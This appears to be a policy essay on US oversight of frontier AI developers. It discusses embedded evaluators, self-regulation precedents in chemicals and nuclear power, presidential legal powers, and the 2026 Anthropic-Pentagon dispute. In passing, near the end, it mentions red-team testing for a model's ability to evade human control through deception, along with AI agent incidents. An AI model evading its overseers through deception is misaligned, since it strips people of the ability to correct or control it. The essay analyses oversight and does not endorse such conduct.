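Money is the most obvious threat to evaluators' independence. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce is taking no fee for its pilot either. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better when it announced the arrangement.

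*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's published work is some evidence that it does not aim only to please the companies that host it. In May 2026, it concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

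SE Gyges' other main objection, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warned that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

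In the two-company example, the evaluators can inspect the companies but cannot fine them. Inspection alone may be enough when the head start is small and each company mainly wants to know that its rival is testing too, but probably not when the head start is large. The rival would also have to trust a report whose supporting evidence it may not be allowed to see.

### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

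The chemical industry has a much longer record of voluntary safety promises. Its main American trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

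The codes specified what procedures companies should have but not how much they should cut pollution. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but, by the time of King and Lenox's study, had never expelled one for falling short.

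King and Lenox used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The safer conclusion is that they found no sign that the programme helped members improve faster.

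Caution is warranted. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving too. They may also have reported emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

The programme later changed. In 2002 a spokesman responded to the findings by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King also became more positive, reporting evidence in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that participants had become more likely to use management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also found that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears, a benefit a company could gain without becoming safer.

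Nuclear power offers a more encouraging case. American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. INPO assesses its members' plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a reactor and that Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000 INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

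INPO also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and government regulation limited the competition between them, so an operator that spent time on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to a faster rival. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete fiercely, which makes INPO's success harder to copy, even with a regulator.

From the two cases, King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know what a company is doing and can act on it. In AI, the outsiders who know what a company is doing are mostly not the ones who can penalize it. METR's staff inside Anthropic are well informed but cannot punish anyone, while the FTC, which can sometimes punish a deceptive promise, has nobody inside the labs. The Commerce Department did use export-control powers to suspend an Anthropic model in June 2026, but no federal law requires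 an evaluator to report a bad finding to an agency or an agency to act on it. The licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act are one attempt to create that link.

Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because federal law required chemical plants to report their emissions every year, whether or not they had joined the program. AI developers are under no comparable federal duty to report, so a similar study of the Accord would have to rely largely on what its signatories chose to reveal.

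## What a president can do without Congress

A president can compel AI companies to do a good deal without a new law, but only by using powers that Congress has already granted, mostly for dealing with weapons, factories or foreign enemies. In 2026 the Trump administration used such powers to make Anthropic switch off two of its models and to shut the company out of defense work. Its main order on frontier models, however, relied on companies' voluntary cooperation.

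### Where an order gets its force

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947, when Congress rewrote labor law, it had rejected a proposal to give presidents that power. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

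Judges now rely mainly on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and challengers usually lose.
- Congress has neither authorized the action nor ruled it out. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer depends heavily on circumstances.
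- The action goes against the will of Congress. The president then has only whatever power the Constitution gives him and Congress cannot limit. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

The Constitution gives presidents no general power to regulate private companies, so an order that binds an AI developer almost always has to fit the first category. Most disputes are therefore about whether an old statute covers a new use. The Supreme Court has made it harder to show that one does. Since 2022 it has required clear authorization before an agency settles a question of great economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges still tend to defer to the executive on national security, which may be why the strongest actions against AI companies have relied on national security grounds.

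### Directing agencies

A president can tell agencies which crimes to prosecute first, which regulations to draft and which software their own staff may use. A new regulation that binds private companies usually takes months because of the public comment process, even when the agency clearly has the power to issue it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows more about testing frontier models than any other agency, but it has almost no power over them. The Commerce Department created it administratively in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. It is part of the department's measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and was set up under NIST's general authority to develop measurements and voluntary standards. That authority does not allow CAISI to demand a model, set a test that a developer must pass or delay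 a release.

CAISI gets access to AI models by agreement with the companies that develop them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving CAISI access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, CAISI and its British counterpart tested one model from each company before release. CAISI can tell a company that a model is dangerously good at hacking, but the company decides what to do about it.

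The body has also had little money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, whereas Britain launched the taskforce that became its institute with £100 million. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The companies whose models the body tests can pay such specialists far more.

### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

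On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the leading role in a new review of frontier models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes, rather than to CAISI. The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to do two things.

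They had to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. They also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers ask whether a model still in development qualifies. Developers could also use the framework to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defenses early.

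A capability threshold avoids some of the problems with counting training operations, since an efficient model does not fall below it merely by using less computing power. But the test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Trump was due to sign an earlier version in front of technology executives on May 21 but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to hinder the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The earlier version would have given the government 90 days for its review, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

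The framework was due on August 1 (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Two days after that deadline, an official confirmed that it was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

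More than ten companies saw the framework at a White House meeting on August 4. It may not have been final, because 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that participants were still discussing whether they needed another session. Officials also told the companies that the review would not, for now, cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption. A check before release matters most for these models because their developers cannot recall them afterward.

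There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because hackers could learn from them and developers could train models to do well on them. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as who decides, how long a review takes and what happens if the government dislikes a result. A coalition from the left and the right called for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects to the secrecy on grounds of competition as well as openness, because the large companies had read the rules and most open-source developers had not.

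It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. 高 reported that in late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the system as a kind of soft compliance, since a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. OpenAI had seen the Commerce Department impose export controls on Anthropic's newest models two weeks earlier.

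### Convening companies and the Super Intelligence Force

Without any statute, a president can invite executives to the White House and ask them for something. Biden obtained the 2023 commitments and Trump obtained the Accord this way. Companies can refuse, but they have more reason to agree when the president can also cancel contracts or restrict exports.

For much of 2026 it was unclear who in the administration spoke for the government on AI safety. In August the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were sharing the work. On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

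The task force gives companies a single point of contact but does not add to the government's legal powers. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and does not regulate private developers. The task force could press the Accord's signatories for dates, as it did in December, but if one missed a deadline, another agency would have to find a statute to act under.

### The Defense Production Act

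Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help supply the Korean War. The act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the president collect information about whether American industry can meet the country's defense needs.

Biden used the information power in October 2023, in the order that the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing very large models or owned very large computing clusters. Until the department wrote its own definitions, the thresholds were:

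| What triggered a report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations |
| Owning a cluster of connected machines in one data center | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum could complete a 10^26 training run in just under 12 days. The threshold for biological models was one-thousandth of the general one, presumably because a small specialized model might still help someone design a pathogen.

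Developers had to report what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the training process and the model weights, who owned the weights, and how the model did in red-team tests. They did not have to pass the tests or wait for the government to respond. Willfully refusing to supply information under the Act is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, though the prison term might deter its executives.

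The legal theory was that national defense increasingly depends on commercial AI, so the government needs to know whether the industry can supply safe and reliable systems. This theory fits the cluster reports well, since the size and location of a data center describe industrial capacity, much as they would for a steel mill. It fits red-team results less well, because whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has little to do with whether the army can buy enough of what it needs. A defender could answer that a model with dangerous flaws would serve the army poorly too.

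No court decided the question. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to require quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The power to put government orders first could be more forceful. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without usage restrictions. Under the existing rules, a company can turn down a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. Hegseth used a different measure instead, so the argument remains untested. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

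### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing the technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export too.

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to models and to access to them.

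Lutnick did this with an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a public regulation. The letter relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, an article in Cyber Security News. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

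Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, Americans included, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement in another letter, which came 18 days after the first, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

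This is the closest a president can come to shutting off a commercial model, and it works within hours. A developer also has little chance of overturning it, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. But the statute concerns foreign access, so a company that could reliably identify its American users could keep serving them, however dangerous the model was. Export rules also generally exclude technology that its owner has already published, which makes them a weak tool against open models. And Commerce had published no safety standard that Anthropic could meet to restore access to its models, so other developers could not learn from the episode how to avoid the same treatment.

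### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He can then block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than any in the Defense Production Act.

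Biden's order relied on this statute to call for a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for malicious hacking. The Commerce Department proposed the rule in January 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office.

The main limit is again that the Act requires a foreign connection, so it gives a president little power over an American developer serving American customers. It also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped Trump from banning TikTok. A company could try the same argument for a model that produces text. In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act further by ruling that it does not authorize tariffs.

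### Federal purchasing as leverage

The government is a large customer and can set conditions on what it buys. The administration's July 2025 AI plan called for frontier models bought by agencies to reflect "objective truth", according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). An agency could also require red-teaming or an outside audit. Such a condition would have legal force that a promise to the White House lacks, because a contractor that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid can owe triple damages. But the conditions must have some connection to buying goods and services efficiently. Several appeals courts blocked Biden's COVID-19 vaccine requirement for contractors' employees because they thought the connection was too weak.

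In 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power to make a developer remove safety restrictions. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute. Anthropic had a two-year defense agreement worth up to $200 million, and its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing partly that Claude was not reliable enough for such work.

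On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a risk to the defense supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. The two threats implied conflicting judgments about whether Anthropic was a danger to national security or essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth's declaration mattered more commercially. Anthropic feared that the two measures together would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, many times the value of the disputed agreement.

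Hegseth then made the formal designation under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: for Anthropic | September 25, 2026: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

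Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The evidence of a security risk was weak. Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, one of his under secretaries emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

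The appeals court judges read the 2018 statute much more broadly. It covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not rule out that risk, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand.

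Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being treated as a security threat. The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in the case, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers.

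Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but not stop contractors from doing business with Anthropic outside that work. Most of the financial pressure came from that wider ban. This could change again, because on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

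A president who wanted stricter safeguards could use the same pressure. If a defense secretary can call a supplier a security risk for refusing to loosen its restrictions, a later one might try to do the same to a supplier that refuses to tighten them. But the pressure works only on companies that need the business, and even the threat of losing billions did not make Anthropic give up its two restrictions.

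### What no order can do

A president cannot create a federal crime. Some statutes, including the emergency powers act, make it a crime to break rules that the president issues under them, but Congress has to provide the penalty. In his June order, Trump could therefore only tell the attorney general to prioritize existing laws, such as those on computer hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Those laws generally require that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. If an AI agent broke into a computer system and nobody had meant it to, prosecutors might have no one to charge.

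A president also cannot appropriate money, because the Constitution leaves that to Congress. The June order applies only as far as funds are available, and Trump could only have his budget director check whether existing programs had spare money for grants for AI tools that find software flaws. A president who wanted CAISI to be ten times its current size could ask Congress for the money or borrow staff from other agencies.

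An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. A federal agency could do so by regulation only if a statute gave it general authority over frontier models, and none does. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws therefore told federal officials to identify laws they considered burdensome, challenge them in court and look for grants to withhold, but it did not repeal any state laws.

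## How AI policy is reversed and how long each instrument lasts

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but several of its products remained. About 16 months later, he changed direction on his own policy and asked developers to let the government examine frontier models before release. Statutes are harder to revoke, though a president can decline to enforce one, and Congress and the courts can narrow it.

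### What became of Biden's order

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said stifled innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. He did so in a document that canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memorandums, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums*.

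When Trump revoked Biden's order, its instructions to agencies ended at once, including the one to collect reports from developers under the Defense Production Act. Actions that agencies had already taken did not automatically end, because a memo or an office can rest on other legal authority. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of AI "dominance". If they could not do that immediately, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed.

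In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced its two Biden-era memos on how agencies should use and buy AI. It could hardly have withdrawn them without a replacement, since statutes from 2020 and 2022 call for such guidance. The Biden-era guidance had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, while the new guidance has a single category, "high-impact" AI. The law firm Covington (2025) listed six duties for agencies that use such systems, including testing before deployment, continuous monitoring and a chance for people to appeal to a human. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that chief AI officers, governance boards and public inventories also survived. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* likewise found more continuity than change in the rules on purchasing.

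It is less certain how closely agencies followed the guidance. The policy analyst Quinn Anex-Ries told FedScoop that their compliance remained to be seen. The guidance also covers only the government's own use of AI, so it does little about a private company training a dangerous model.

The AI Safety Institute survived under another name. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the institute's main work, which was testing models by agreement with their developers. Lutnick added the tasks of examining foreign models for hidden back doors and opposing foreign regulations that Washington considers burdensome.

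The reporting requirement fared worst. In September 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce published a draft regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required developers to disclose each quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months, and then to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The draft was narrower than Biden's interim rules because it left out the separate threshold for biological models and covered only clusters with network links above 300 gigabits per second, up from 100.

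The Commerce Department never finished its draft rule. The draft cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order as well as Biden's order, so a later president could probably revive it without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

A finished regulation might not have lasted either. In its final week, the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and the weights of some closed models, with some requirements due to take effect on May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. Officials already had instructions not to enforce it, although the department had not yet published a formal repeal, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

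### The turn within the Trump administration

Commerce promised to replace Biden's chip rule, but on March 13, 2026, it withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Eight days earlier, the department had called Biden's version "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". People who knew the new draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too, and a former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreements inside the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

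The June 2 order on frontier models was a bigger change. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a sharp break, while *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a CNBC reporter who called it a "slightly weaker version" of what people had expected. Both descriptions are fair. In January 2025 Trump had treated Biden's safety measures as obstacles, and now he wanted the government to see certain models before other outsiders did. But he had cut the review from 90 days to 30, and officials still could not block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

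According to 王 (2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, an article in a Chinese defense newspaper, some in the industry had pressed for 14 days, and 30 was the compromise. 王 attributes the policy change partly to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and partly to public unease. The newspaper is a distant source on White House bargaining, but the explanation about models fits the order's focus on cyber capabilities.

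Trump's public statements that autumn were harder to follow. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On September 29 he secured the Accord from the six companies, compared it to "a constitution" and vowed not to "stifle" the technology, according to Basu. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

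Apart from the "hoax" remark, these statements are roughly consistent. Trump accepts oversight that he can start, adjust and stop himself, and objects to rules that would bind companies regardless of his views. This doesn't help a company plan a year ahead much, because it still has to guess what he will want.

### How long orders and federal programs last

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) used survival analysis to study the revocation of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. The method estimates the chance that an order ends in a given year, assuming it has lasted that long, so it can include orders that were still in force when the data ended. Orders were more likely to be revoked under a president whose views were far from those of the president who signed them. Orders signed during conflict between the president and Congress lasted longer, which Thrower attributed in *Executive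 Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* to their higher quality and broader support.

Thrower's main findings are weaker when one mass revocation is excluded. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 executive orders at once, most of them obsolete, and these make up about 23% of the revocations in the data.

In a later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, Thrower reported that presidents altered half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, and some orders fell into more than one group. Presidents were less likely to change an order when they were unpopular or faced a hostile or united Congress.

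The average order therefore lasts longer than its reputation suggests. But many orders deal with administrative matters that no later president cares about, and Biden's AI order was a campaign target. He signed it while Republicans controlled the House, which according to Thrower should have helped it last. The data may also be out of date. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama nine of Bush's and Trump 11 of Obama's. Trump canceled 78 actions on one day in 2025. That count includes memorandums, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that wholesale reversal has become more common.

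An order's effects can outlast the order itself. In 2015 Obama recalled tracked armored vehicles that the military had passed on to police forces. Trump canceled that order in 2017, but by then the military had scrapped many of the vehicles. An order can also build support for its policy. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model to argue that a group too weak to win a new law can gain from a sympathetic president's order, which may in turn soften opposition to the policy. This may help explain why CAISI survived and the reporting rule did not. CAISI gives developers a single point of contact in Washington and cannot order them to do anything, while the reporting rule meant paperwork for them.

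Statutes don't last as long as many people assume. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) examined all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and elimination. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that these were more common when control of Congress switched parties. Congress can end a program by refusing to fund it, but a duty on private companies to publish a safety framework costs the government little. The finding is therefore more worrying for a testing body like CAISI than for a disclosure law.

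Even a famous statute can lose important parts. Scheffler (2024) traced provisions of the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, that Congress or the courts later removed or cut back. Some never took effect. For instance, Congress twice postponed a tax on expensive employer health plans, then repealed it in 2019. A long delay before a duty begins can make a bill easier to pass, but it also gives opponents time to organize before the duty has done any good. The FRONTIER Act would carry a mild form of this risk, since its main duties would begin about a year after enactment.

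### How a statute can weaken without repeal

The law on TikTok is the clearest recent example of non-enforcement. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business by January 19, 2025, or app stores and hosting companies would have to stop carrying the app. The law allowed one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was well advanced. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline. On January 20 Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he kept extending the pause until the owner completed a deal a year later.

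The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, so an app store that served all of TikTok's roughly 170 million American users could in theory have owed $850 billion. Apple and Google had removed the app, but despite this potential liability they restored it in February 2025 after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

The companies had good reason to want the letter. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a later president might have sought them for violations committed while Trump was ignoring the law. An unenforced statute can therefore still deter some violations, unlike a revoked order. But since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), judges have rarely forced an agency to bring an enforcement case. If only the executive branch can enforce an AI safety law, the law's effect will depend heavily on who is president.

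Congress can also weaken an agency by cutting its funding while leaving its duties in place. In July 2025 it lowered the maximum that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may draw from the Federal Reserve, from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's operating expenses. It did not repeal the consumer laws that the bureau enforces.

A president can also weaken a statute by controlling the officials who enforce it. Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, telling them that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump.

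In *Trump v. Slaughter* the majority reasoned that because the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. In the majority's view, executive power includes writing binding regulations, deciding cases within an agency and suing in the government's name. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the court upheld its governors' protection the same day. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that no clause of the Constitution deals specifically with removal and that the majority had unsettled more than a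 century of practice.

Congress could still create an AI safety commission, but it probably could not protect its members from dismissal if they could regulate or sue developers. The FTC, which might punish a company for misleading customers about its safety promises, now answers to the president who brokered the Accord.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote. These rules would restrain a president who wanted a commission to act rashly, but would do little to stop one who wanted it to do nothing, because he could dismiss a few members and leave their seats empty. After Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board spent most of the year with too few members to decide cases.

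Courts can also narrow a statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned its 1984 *Chevron* decision, under which judges deferred to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. Judges may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress can expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion.

The loss of judicial deference to agencies' interpretations weakens a regulator that relies on vague language. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without defining "loss of control", the Commerce Department could propose a broad meaning, but a developer could ask a judge to adopt a narrower one. It also makes some reversals harder. Under *Chevron*, an agency could adopt one reasonable interpretation under one president and the opposite under the next. The Federal Communications Commission imposed net neutrality rules on internet providers in 2015, dropped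 them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In January 2025 an appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and struck the rules down, so a future commission will struggle to bring them back unless Congress or the Supreme Court intervenes.

### What reversal costs, and what it allows

Companies spend less on complying with rules they do not expect to last. Suppose a hypothetical rule requires a $12 million testing laboratory, and a company without one would pay $4 million a year in penalties. If the rule is certain to last five years, the laboratory saves $20 million and is worth building. If there is a 60% chance that a new president will cancel the rule after one year, the expected saving falls to $10.4 million, and the company does better to wait. A company that does invest may lose its money, as happened to exporters who prepared for the 2025 chip rule before its cancellation was announced two days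 ahead of the deadline.

Investors also react to political uncertainty. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) links a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares after the November elections to expectations of a Democratic Congress, though other factors may also have contributed.

The main loss for safety is information. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule before Biden left office, developers would have owed five rounds of quarterly reports by the time Trump signed his June 2026 order. The department planned to ask for red-team results on dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to evade human control through deception. The reports might not have prevented any of the AI agent incidents of 2026, but officials would have faced them knowing more about what companies had already seen in their own tests.

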